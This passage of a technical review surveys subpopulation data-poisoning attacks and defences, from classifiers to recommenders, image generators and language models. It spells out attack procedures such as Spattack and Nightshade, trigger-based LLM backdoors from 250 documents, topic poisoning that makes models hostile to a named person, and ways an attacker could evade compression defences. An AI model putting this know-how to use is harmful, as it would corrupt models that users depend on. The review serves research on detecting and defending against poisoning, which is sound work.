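The researchers repeated the experiment on UCI Adult, using a linear SVM and a training set of 15,682 people. They formed groups from every combination of up to three features, such as occupation, sex and education, and kept only the people with low incomes. They then removed the groups that the clean model already got mostly wrong, which left 2,736. The loss difference again correlated strongly with difficulty, and the other three properties did not.

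A group's description was a poor predictor of how hard it was to attack. Among women in clerical jobs, those whose relationship status was "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07 (about 1,100 poisons), while those listed as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02 (about 310). Yet the two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

One easily understood property, ambient positivity, did help explain how hard some groups were to attack. It is the share of high earners among all the people who fit a group's description, and groups with a higher share tended to need fewer poisons. The worked example suggests why. If the group at the edge also had 20 neighbours with the attacker's label, which the clean model gets wrong and the target model gets right, the loss difference would fall from 110 to 70, and 36 poisons would be enough. But difficulty still varied widely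 among groups with similar sizes, perfect clean accuracy and an ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3.

The finding on group size needs careful interpretation because difficulty here means the total number of poisons, not the number per group member. Attacking people who had never married took 1,490 poisons, while attacking divorced craft and repair workers took 281. But the first group is surely much larger, so that attack may well have used fewer poisons per member.

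### Measures for deep networks

A deep network has no single straight boundary, and its loss difference depends on which of many possible target models one finds. Xu and colleagues propose substitutes that need no attack, although they test them only on single images. The closest to the loss difference is the poisoning distance:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f_{\theta_c-\eta g}(x^t)=y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

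Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target image $x^t$ with the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The distance is the smallest single step along this gradient that makes the clean model give the wrong answer. Unlike the loss difference, it does not measure how much the step harms predictions on other images.

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers compared the hardest wrong label to induce with the easiest. The easiest label had the smaller distance in eight classes. For horses, the hardest label had the smaller distance, at 0.106 compared with 0.137 for the easiest.

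Images that clean models classified reliably during training proved harder to attack. The researchers measured this reliability by recording how often the models were right about each image over the course of training, averaged over 100 training runs. This record can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the finished model's confidence. In a test on pictures of planes, the finished models were almost certain of the right answer for two sets of images. The attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the set that models had classified correctly in 99.6 per cent of the checks during training, and 91 per cent of the time on the set they had classified correctly in 92.5 per cent of the checks.

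The history was less useful elsewhere. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, the images with the worst history were sometimes the hardest to attack. In one test, attacks on them succeeded 25 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the images with the best history. Xu and colleagues think the models had not learned that dataset well enough for the history to mean much.

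### Do larger networks lose more accuracy?

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues examined the effect of model size with 1,626 poisoning runs on tables, text and images. They defined every group by annotations. In CivilComments, a collection of internet comments, a group combines a topic with a label, such as non-toxic comments about Buddhists. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, it combines features such as age, hair colour and skin tone.

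The attacker flips labels until the group has one or two wrong labels for each right one. The last two columns show how much greater the average target damage was in the largest model than in the smallest:

| Dataset and task | Models | Groups | One wrong label per right one | Two wrong labels per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, income | Logistic regression and small networks of several sizes | 63 | 82% | 89% |
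| CivilComments, toxicity | BERT Tiny, Small and Medium, DistilBERT | 32 | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA, gender | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 9 | 0% | 22% |

These percentages are relative. If the smallest model lost 20 points of accuracy, a figure of 45 per cent would mean the largest lost 29 points.

The trend holds on average in all three datasets, but not in every group. With two wrong labels for every right one, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 comment groups, and the larger CelebA models did worse on six of eight groups. If size made no difference and each group were an independent coin toss, the larger model would do worse on at least this many groups about 6 per cent of the time for the comments and 14 per cent for CelebA.

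Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. On the 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, BERT Tiny lost 2 per cent of its accuracy and BERT Medium lost 82 per cent. For the largest groups, the damage differed between models by only one or two points, because so many wrong labels changed even the small models' predictions. Accuracy on the smallest groups hardly fell in any model. The paper's abstract says attacks on small groups often go "undetected by these models", meaning that the models did not learn the attack, not that a defender failed to notice it.

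Damage also differed between datasets. For a group that made up 3 per cent of the training data, damage to the largest model was up to 80 per cent on UCI Adult, about 35 per cent on CivilComments and about 25 per cent on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model learns the attack more easily when the features that define the group are part of its input, as race and education are in UCI Adult, whereas a face model has to infer age from pixels. But the gap may be smaller than these figures imply, because the paper also reports average damage of 79 per cent for a group of comments that made up 2 per cent of the training data.

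Their finding that small groups are hard to attack seems to conflict with that of Rose and colleagues, who found no link between a group's size and the difficulty of attacking it. How each team measured the amount of poison could explain much of the conflict. Flipping two thirds of the labels changes 19 labels in the smallest comment group and about 3,700 in a group of 5,541. If an attack needs a few hundred wrong labels whatever the group's size, it will fail on the small group and succeed on the large one. In that case, an attacker who can add examples, rather than only flip labels, could still harm a small group by adding many more poisoned examples than the group has members.

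### Capacity or something else?

Gupta and colleagues attribute the trend to capacity, reasoning that larger models memorise more and so should depend more on the labels within each group. But their models also differ in other ways that could explain the trend.

All four language models were pretrained. A larger pretrained model may start with a clearer representation of a topic such as Buddhism, and could then apply the wrong label to the whole topic without memorising anything. DistilBERT was also trained partly to imitate a larger model (distillation). Pretraining cannot explain the whole trend, because the trend was strongest in the small networks for UCI Adult, which were presumably not pretrained.

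Jagielski and colleagues likewise found that the attacks did much more damage to the large VGG-16 than to their small CIFAR-10 network, but only VGG-16 had been pretrained on ImageNet.

Accuracy before the attack is another possible cause. Larger models usually start with higher accuracy, so they have greater target damage even when they end at the same accuracy as smaller ones. A model that falls from 95 per cent to 45 has a target damage of 50 points, while one that falls from 70 to 45 has a target damage of 25. This cannot be the full explanation either, since the larger models also ended with lower accuracy on most groups.

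Training length is harder to rule out. A model that trains for longer has more opportunity to fit the wrong labels, and *Fragile Giants* does not report how long each model trained. Evidence that this matters comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained language models on text with a controlled share $\varepsilon$ of random poison, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly followed

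$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both $C$ and $a$ drifted as a model of 774 million parameters trained, so two models can differ in sensitivity because they are at different stages of training. When Halder and colleagues compared models at the same stage, both values rose with model size. A higher $a$ reduces the damage when $\varepsilon$ is small, so large models are not more sensitive at every dose. Suppose a small model has $C=1$ and $a=0.5$, and a large one has $C=2$ and $a=0.8$. With 25 per cent poison, the large model has more damage (0.66 compared with 0.50), but with 1 per cent it has less (0.05 compared with 0.10). They measured the overall quality of the models, not the damage to a group.

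Isolating the effect of model capacity would require training several sizes of one architecture from scratch, stopping each at the same clean accuracy, and repeating each run with different random seeds.

### Language models and the number of poisons

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide some of this control in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same amounts of data and poison. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models generally picked up more of the unwanted behaviour.

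One of their three datasets resembles an attack on a natural group. The harmful examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, with no trigger, and the researchers tested the models on 50 questions not in the training data. Here too, the conclusion depended on training length, since the effect of model size on this bias was not statistically significant after three passes through the data (p = 0.08) but was after four (p = 0.03).

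Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend, with less bias in the larger versions. Bowen and colleagues name distillation as a possible reason. They add that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the larger ones may not be especially robust.

In practice, developers also train larger models on more data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the training text. This did not protect the larger models in experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on an amount of text suited to its size. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although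 the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

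This result may not carry over to natural groups. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so a model can learn the backdoor and still fit the clean data as well as before, and the loss difference is close to zero however large the dataset becomes. But a natural group has correctly labelled members in the clean data, and their number grows with the dataset. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, a training set of 50,000 examples contains about 50 members, and 250 mislabelled examples outnumber them five to one. In a training set of a million, about 1,000 members outnumber the same 250 mislabelled examples four to one.

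Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors. Their result is more likely to hold for a target missing from the clean data, such as the cars that Chen and colleagues attacked.

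## Does the approach work on recommenders, language models and image generators?

Nearly all the attacks described so far make a classifier choose a wrong label. Recommenders, image generators and language models instead produce ranked lists, pictures and text, which often have no single right answer. Researchers have attacked natural groups of users, prompts or questions in all three kinds of system, but their tests differ in how much they show about the effect on unseen group members.

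### Recommenders: a group of users

A recommender predicts which items, such as films, a user will like. It represents each user and each item by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from the embeddings of each user-item pair. In a federated recommender, each user's history and embedding stay on the user's device, which sends the server only gradients for the item embeddings and the shared scoring network.

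Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, designed an attack that promotes chosen items to one group of users and hides them from everyone else. In their example, a seller wants a recommender to show health supplements to older people. The attacker picks a list of items, such as medicines and walking sticks, and defines the group with a filter function that selects every user who has interacted with all of them.

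The attacker cannot see anyone's history or embedding. He controls a few fake users, who receive the item embeddings and the scoring network in each round and may send back any gradients they like. In each round he does the following:

1. He extends his list with the items whose embeddings are most similar to the list's average.
2. He invents ten users who like everything on the extended list and ten who like random other items, and trains embeddings for them.
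3. He pushes the two sets of embeddings apart by adding the loss below, where $u^t$ is an invented member of the group, $u^n$ is an invented outsider, and $\delta$ is the distance at which the pushing stops.
4. He changes the promoted items' embeddings so that they score high with the invented members and low with the invented outsiders. He also moves them towards the embeddings of the listed items, which the group already uses.
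5. He sends the resulting gradients to the server.

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dis}}=\tfrac12\,\max\big(0,\ \delta-\|u^t-u^n\|\big)^2$$

In step 4 he also adjusts the weight of the two aims. If a promoted item still ranks low with the invented members, he gives more weight to promoting it.

The researchers tested the attack on two collections of film ratings, MovieLens-100K (943 users) and MovieLens-1M (6,040 users), and on data from the games shop Steam (3,753 users). Fake users made up 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of the total, which is about six on MovieLens-1M. The table shows how many users had a promoted item among their top recommendations, leaving out users who had already interacted with it:

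| Dataset | Top 5, group | Top 5, others | Top 10, group | Top 10, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 100% | 6.31% | 100% | 38.40% |
| MovieLens-1M | 100% | 3.82% | 100% | 12.28% |
| Steam | 100% | 6.28% | 100% | 57.72% |

Yan and colleagues compared this attack with seven earlier ones, all designed to reach every user. On MovieLens-1M, four of the seven also put the items in the top five for the whole group, but they did the same for 32 to 100 per cent of other users. On Steam, one earlier attack was more selective in the top ten, reaching 77 per cent of the group and 4 per cent of the others. On MovieLens-1M, the top-five rate in the group fell from 100 to 28 per cent without step 3, which separates the invented users.

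The perfect scores were measured on small groups. On MovieLens-100K, only seven users had watched all ten films on the list. The 6.31 per cent of other users who saw a promoted film in their top five amounts to about 59 people, so nearly nine in ten of those who saw one were outside the group. A seller of supplements might not mind reaching these extra people, but they make the attack less discreet than the percentages suggest.

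The lists were also random samples of popular items, so the researchers did not test a natural group such as older people. Someone who has watched ten randomly chosen popular films has probably watched many others, so the group may be the heaviest users.

The attacker never saw any member of the group, a stricter condition than in the image experiments, where the attacker had 10 or 20 photographs. But every user in the test also took part in training, and Yan and colleagues did not measure the effect on users who join later. The attack works through gradients, so it is not data poisoning in the strict sense.

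### Image generators: prompts about one concept

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) poisoned such models against a single concept, so that prompts mentioning a dog, for example, produced cats. The targeted group is every prompt that contains the concept, and the attack works without the user typing a trigger. The researchers released the tool to deter companies from training on artists' work without permission, and it was downloaded 250,000 times in five days.

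The attacker can add captioned pictures to the training data and has a publicly available image generator, but has no access to the victim's training. The attacker relies on even huge datasets containing relatively few examples of any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1 per cent of captions mention dogs, and 92 per cent of concepts each appear in less than 0.04 per cent of captions.

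The simplest version of the attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats, the equivalent of label flipping. It was tested on a model trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each concept. An automatic classifier classified the attack as successful 77 per cent of the time with 500 poisoned pairs and 92 per cent with 1,000.

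Nightshade itself uses matching captions and pictures:

1. The attacker chooses real captions that are closely about dogs, together with their photographs.
2. He asks the public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times, to get typical cats.
3. He changes each dog photograph slightly until its features in the generator resemble those of one typical cat.

The attack uses feature matching again, with a separate anchor for each poison. Natural pictures of dogs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel, while the poisons all push the model in nearly the same direction. The attack began to work with 50 poisons, succeeding 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and its success rate exceeded 84 per cent with 200. When the victim trained a different model from the one used to build the poisons, 200 poisons succeeded 72 to 90 per cent of the time.

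An attack succeeds here if the classifier labels the image as anything other than the requested concept, so the measure is closer to target damage than to the success rate used for cars and birds. Unpoisoned models produced such mismatches less than 8 per cent of the time.

Three of the four victims were pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion XL, which the researchers updated with 100,000 new pairs. At a frequency of 0.1 per cent, about 100 of their captions would mention dogs, so 200 poisons would outnumber those captions two to one. The attack might need more poisons if the developer used a larger update.

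For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned examples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean examples related to the concept, averaging about 2 per cent of them. The classifier experiments needed a far higher share, one wrong label for every one or two correct ones. The proportional rise also supports the argument that natural groups differ from inserted triggers, which needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples however much clean data the model had.

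The damage spread to related concepts. The researchers measured how far other words lay from the poisoned one in the model's representation of text, and counted two words as related if the distance was below 4.8. These are the success rates on Stable Diffusion XL:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
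| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A user therefore cannot avoid the attack by writing "puppy" instead of "dog". Whether the failures on "puppy" count as target damage or collateral damage depends on where the attacker draws the group's boundary. The failures on words at distances of 6 to 9 are harder to count as target damage, because those words fall outside the researchers' own threshold for being related to the target.

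Shan and colleagues also tested over 300 other prompts for each concept, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest, a blue dog, or a dog seen from behind. The attack succeeded 89 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the plain prompt. They do not describe removing similar captions from the poisons, but 200 captions from the web could have matched only a few of these prompts, so this is good evidence that the attack reaches unseen members of the group. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, although the prompt did not mention fantasy.

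When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once with 100 poisoned samples each, Stable Diffusion XL produced bad pictures even for untargeted prompts. Those 25,000 samples made up a fifth of the combined training data, about as much as an ordinary availability attack uses. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Language models: questions about one topic

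An attacker who wants a model to give hostile answers about a politician or a company can poison it to do this however the question is worded, or only when a trigger phrase appears. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* uses the term "identity trigger" for the first kind of attack, because the attacker doesn't change the input. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studies both kinds. In one version the fine-tuned model favours a named entity whenever it comes up, and in the other a trigger word activates the preference.

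*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of a natural topic. The researchers fine-tuned six language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to write negatively about Elon Musk. They used up to 592 poisoned examples, each pairing an ordinary question about him with a hostile answer. For most of the models, these made up 10 per cent of the training examples. The attack succeeded on 55 to 100 per cent of 100 held-out prompts about Musk, depending on the model. It could also affect answers to questions that did not name him. One model's answer to a question about Tesla's reliance on its "gigafactories" included a complaint about the owner's broken promises.

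Some features of the test favour the attack. Another language model generated both the training and the test prompts from the same eight categories, so the test prompts probably resemble the poisoned ones more than real users' questions would. The success rate also leaves out answers that do not discuss Musk, and the published table does not show how often an unpoisoned model is negative about him.

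The same table gives a rate of 0 to 3 per cent on prompts about other subjects. This is weak evidence that the damage stayed within the topic, because the scoring counts only negative remarks about Musk. A model that now made negative remarks about every company founder could still score close to zero.

Poisoning during pretraining had a less lasting effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They used 40 questions with answers as poison and 20 others for the test. The score is how often the model finds an answer that favours the attacker's company more probable than the same answer with the names swapped:

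| Model size | Clean, after pretraining | Poisoned, after pretraining | Clean, after instruction tuning | Poisoned, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

In these results, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, used no poisoned data and removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The remaining difference of 2.6 points in the largest model could be due to chance, because the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies.

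The held-out test may also be easier than it looks. The main text describes 60 handwritten questions with answers for each pair of companies, but the appendix describes 20 variants that fit three layouts. If the 60 are those 20 variants written in each of the three layouts, some test questions could be poisoned questions in another layout.

The attacker in this study can only post comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimate that 3.4 per cent of pages accept comments, 71.9 per cent of comments survive text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then pass the quality filters. An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds about 0.13 per cent of the time. Even the lowest dose they tested on the largest model, 0.001 per cent, is about 520,000 tokens (pieces of words). If each comment carries one poison of roughly 50 tokens, the attacker needs about 10,000 comments to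 survive and would have to try nearly eight million pages. This dose raised the score by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

Other recent studies add less. *Propaganda AI* (2025) used 100 negative questions and answers about one public figure to make four models consistently negative about that person. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) targeted the whole topic of AI in a tweet sentiment classifier and tested it on 300 held-out texts about AI. A language model generated the texts about AI, while the clean examples were real tweets, so the classifier could have learned to recognise generated text instead of the topic.

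### Which of these are subpopulation attacks?

Nightshade and the attack on Musk are both subpopulation attacks by the definitions used for images. Hughes and colleagues call the attack on Musk a backdoor, as researchers often do with attacks on a topic, but people supply the "trigger" themselves when they ask ordinary questions about him.

An attack that works on new wordings does not necessarily target a natural group. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe", and tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. This is a backdoor with a flexible trigger, because the researchers inserted the name into unrelated requests, as an attacker would add a sticker to a road sign. In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor up to 97 per cent of the time,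 so the attacker did not control which names would work.

Two further studies resemble subpopulation attacks but have different targets. *PARASITE* (2025) poisons the instructions given to a trained model, not its training data, though it carefully separates the ten paraphrases of each question used to build the attack from the ten used to test it. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker chooses a category of outputs rather than inputs, such as countries in Central America, and the poisoned model inserts members of that category into its answers.

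| Target | Does the attacker alter inputs at test time? | Test on unseen members | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who share a list of items | No | Unseen by the attacker, but all took part in training | Subpopulation attack through gradients |
| Prompts about one concept | No | Over 300 other prompts per concept | Subpopulation attack |
| Questions about Elon Musk | No | 100 held-out prompts | Subpopulation attack |
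| Questions comparing two companies | No | 20 held-out questions per pair | Subpopulation attack |
| Requests with a politician's name inserted | Yes | A name not used in training | Backdoor |

Target damage is harder to measure in some of these systems, because there is no right answer to whether Citroën is better than Renault, and a recommendation is only more or less welcome. The researchers instead count the outputs that the attacker wants and compare that count with an unpoisoned model's, as in the table of company preferences.

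Research on recommenders lacks an experiment that uses a list of items associated with a real group, such as medicines and walking sticks for older people, and measures how well the attack works on users who join after the poisoning.

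## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Mislabelled poisons have labels that conflict with their content, unlike clean-label poisons. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) therefore recommends auditing labels to counter mislabelled poisons, and examining the network's internal representations or making training more robust to counter clean-label ones. A defence against one kind can be useless against the other; for example, compressing an image does not correct its label.

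### Dropping the examples that fit worst

TRIM, a defence designed for linear regression, relies on poisons having a higher loss than genuine examples:

1. The developer trains a model on all $n$ examples.
2. He calculates every example's loss and sets aside the $m$ examples with the highest loss, where $m$ is his estimate of the number of poisons.
3. He trains a new model on the others, recalculates the loss of all $n$ examples, and again sets aside the worst $m$.
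4. He repeats step 3 until the selection stops changing.

SEVER uses gradients instead of losses. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$, $\bar g$ the average gradient, and $v$ the direction in which the gradients vary most. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores

$$s_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and trains again.

Jagielski and colleagues tested both on the UTKFace model with only its last layer retrained. They ran up to five rounds and gave each defence the exact number of poisons, which a real developer would not know. These are the target damages for four heavily damaged clusters at a poisoning rate of 2:

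| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 18% |

TRIM removed all the damage in one group and none in another. On average, it reduced the damage from 33 to 12 per cent, while SEVER reduced it to about 18 per cent. At a rate of 1, TRIM reduced the average damage from 19 to 14 per cent and SEVER reduced it to 9 per cent, so neither defence was consistently better.

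Some of this reduction may not be due to the defences, because the researchers chose groups that had suffered high damage without a defence. On film reviews, TRIM did not help when they retrained only BERT's last block and classifier, but it reduced the damage by about 8 per cent when they fine-tuned all of BERT.

### Twenty real examples and thirty poisons

Jagielski and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which TRIM makes the attack worse. It has three groups of 20 real examples, and the attacker adds 30 mislabelled examples to the second group. A logistic regression trained on all of this data leans towards the wrong label for that group. TRIM then discards the real examples as if they were the poisons, and the new model is even more wrong. SEVER gave similar results.

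A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the model fits the other two groups well and gives the same answer for every example in the poisoned group. To minimise its loss, it gives the wrong label a probability of 30/50, or 0.6:

| Examples in the group | Number | Probability of their label | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 30 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Real examples | 20 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

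TRIM has to set aside 30 examples. It sets aside the 20 real ones first, because their loss is higher, and then 10 of the poisons. The next model trains on a group that contains only poisons, so it gives the wrong label a probability close to 1. The real examples now have an even higher loss, so TRIM never returns them to the training set.

With 10 poisons instead of 30, the wrong label would have a probability of one third. The poisons would have a loss of 1.10 and the real examples 0.41, so TRIM would remove exactly the poisons. In this simple case, TRIM strengthens whichever label has the majority in the group.

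In the face experiments, TRIM had its greatest success at a poisoning rate of 2, and at 0.5 it left the damage to one group unchanged at 12 per cent. By the reasoning above, it should have worked at 0.5 and failed at 2. The face model evidently did not give the same answer for a whole group, and correct labels on similar faces outside the group may have helped TRIM identify the poisons. A developer cannot tell in advance which case applies.

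### Searching the representations for poisons

Two other defences, both designed against backdoors, use the network's representations of the training examples. Activation clustering divides each class into two clusters and removes the smaller one. Spectral signatures computes the same kind of score as SEVER, but from each example's representation instead of its gradient, and removes the highest-scoring examples.

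Jagielski and colleagues tried both on the most damaged group in each of two datasets. The poisoning rate was 1 for UTKFace and 2 for the film reviews:

| Dataset | Defence | Poisons found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| UTKFace, last layer | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% |
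| IMDB, all of BERT | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% | 47.7% |
| IMDB, all of BERT | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% | 51.7% |

Activation clustering found all of the roughly 40 poisons in the face dataset, but it discarded about 1,800 photographs, including more than 40 real ones for each poison. Target damage barely fell, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the loss of so much training data. Collateral damage was 3.8 per cent.

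The method removes a cluster from every class, including classes without poison. Photographs of faces probably cluster naturally, by age for example, so a developer trying to protect a demographic group may discard many of the photographs of that group or another.

On the film reviews, spectral signatures did slightly worse than chance. The defence removed 15 per cent of the reviews and caught 13.3 per cent of the poisons, while removing the same number at random would have caught about 15 per cent. Backdoor poisons share a trigger that real examples lack, but the poisons in a label-flipping attack are ordinary members of the group. Any feature that separates these poisons from the rest of the data is likely to separate the group's real members too.

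### Compressing the images

Clean-label poisons depend on small pixel changes, so a developer can try to erase these before training. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, the first version of the study of cars and birds, tested three ways of doing this with a ResNet-18 and the car targets:

| Defence | Success rate | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Errors in 10,000 test images |
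|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 91.99% | 801 |
| Gaussian blur | 90.02% | 91.92% | 808 |
| JPEG compression | 0.07% | 83.60% | 1,640 |
| Reduced bit depth | 2.48% | 89.28% | 1,072 |

JPEG compression stopped the attack almost completely but doubled the number of ordinary errors. Reducing the bit depth to four possible values for each colour was nearly as effective and increased ordinary errors by about a third. Both defences add errors on every kind of image, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

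The blur result is not evidence that blurring fails. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the standard deviation sets how fast the weights fall with distance. Chen and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels. At a distance of one pixel, the weight relative to the centre is then

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1^2}{2\times0.1^2}\Big)=e^{-50}\approx2\times10^{-22}$$

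so the filter leaves the image practically unchanged. A stronger blur might have weakened the attack, at some cost in accuracy.

JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. *Shield* (2018), a study of attacks at test time, explains that the rounding suppresses fine patterns most, because people hardly notice them. Much of a poison's noise is probably in these patterns.

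### Could the attacker prepare for compression?

An attacker who expects compression could put the changes into patterns that survive it. Chen and colleagues set the JPEG quality to 10 out of 100. In the standard table for that quality, the rounding step is 80 for the pattern of uniform brightness and 255 for the finest pattern. Raising every colour value in a block by 16, the limit in these experiments, changes the strength of the uniform pattern by 128, which is more than one step, so the change survives rounding. With the same limit, the strength of the finest pattern can change by at most about 105, so if it was close to zero before, it rounds back to zero.

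The attacker would have far fewer patterns to choose from, and coarse changes may not carry enough of the target's gradient. He also needs gradients to design the changes, but rounding has no useful gradient. *Shield* notes that this hinders an attacker, but that he can still estimate the effect of compression. For example, he could replace the rounding with a smooth function while he adjusts the pixels.

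Reduced bit depth has a similar weakness. If the four values are 0, 85, 170 and 255, a red value of 200 becomes 170. Raising it to 210 has no effect, but raising it to 216 turns it into 255, so the reduction enlarges a change of 16 to one of 85. If colour values are evenly spread, about three in eight lie within 16 of a point where the result switches, and an attacker could concentrate on those.

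Chen and colleagues do not report testing either defence against an attacker who expects it, and nobody appears to have run such a test for clean-label attacks on groups. Earlier work suggests the test would be worthwhile. Geiping and colleagues' attack became far more successful once they accounted for the victim's flips and crops, and an attacker could also account for compression.

In research on test-time attacks, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed the effect of small pixel changes but failed as the changes grew. A developer could make the compression harder to predict, as *Shield* does by picking one of four quality levels at random for each block. The success rates of 0.07 and 2.48 per cent were measured against an attacker who had not prepared for the defence, so they are best read as the lowest rates a developer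 could hope for.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Another approach leaves the images alone and changes the training. Differentially private training was invented to stop a model from revealing its training data. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a length $C$ and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}g_i\,\min\big(1,\,C/\|g_i\|\big)+\text{noise}\Big)$$

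If the limit $C$ is 2, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 2, and a gradient of length 1 stays the same. Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, and Chen and colleagues' attack gives clean-label poisons longer gradients too, so the limit should reduce the influence of both. It also reduces the influence of correctly labelled examples from rare groups, which the model has not yet learned, so it may reduce accuracy on the groups a developer wants to protect.

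Differential privacy's mathematical guarantee is of little use against hundreds of poisoned examples. In its simplest form, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{b}$, and changing $k$ examples by at most $e^{kb}$. With $b=0.1$, the maximum factor is about 1.1 for one poisoned example and 2.7 for ten. For 500, it is about $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large to limit the attack in practice.

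Evidence of any protection beyond that has to come from experiments. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that gradient shaping forced a clean-label attacker using several poisoned examples to add more, but did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) introduced EPIc, a defence that removes examples during training. The study found that the poisons responsible for an attack have gradients that move away from those of their class and, for a time, differ from one another early in training, before the model starts to misclassify the target. EPIc therefore groups the examples by their gradients and drops the isolated ones. The study also found that dropping the examples with the highest loss, as TRIM does, removed more clean data and still missed the effective poisons.

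In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tried differentially private training and EPIc against their attack on groups. About 20 per cent of the target images were still affected. Xu and colleagues found large differences between single-image targets, so some object may remain vulnerable from nearly every angle despite this average.

### Starting from two confirmed poisons

*SAGE*, from October 2026, is the newest of these defences. It requires the developer to have already identified a few poisons. In the CIFAR-10 tests, he has 22 checked images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, measures how similar every other training image is to these 22. The estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

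$$\hat p_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,p_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

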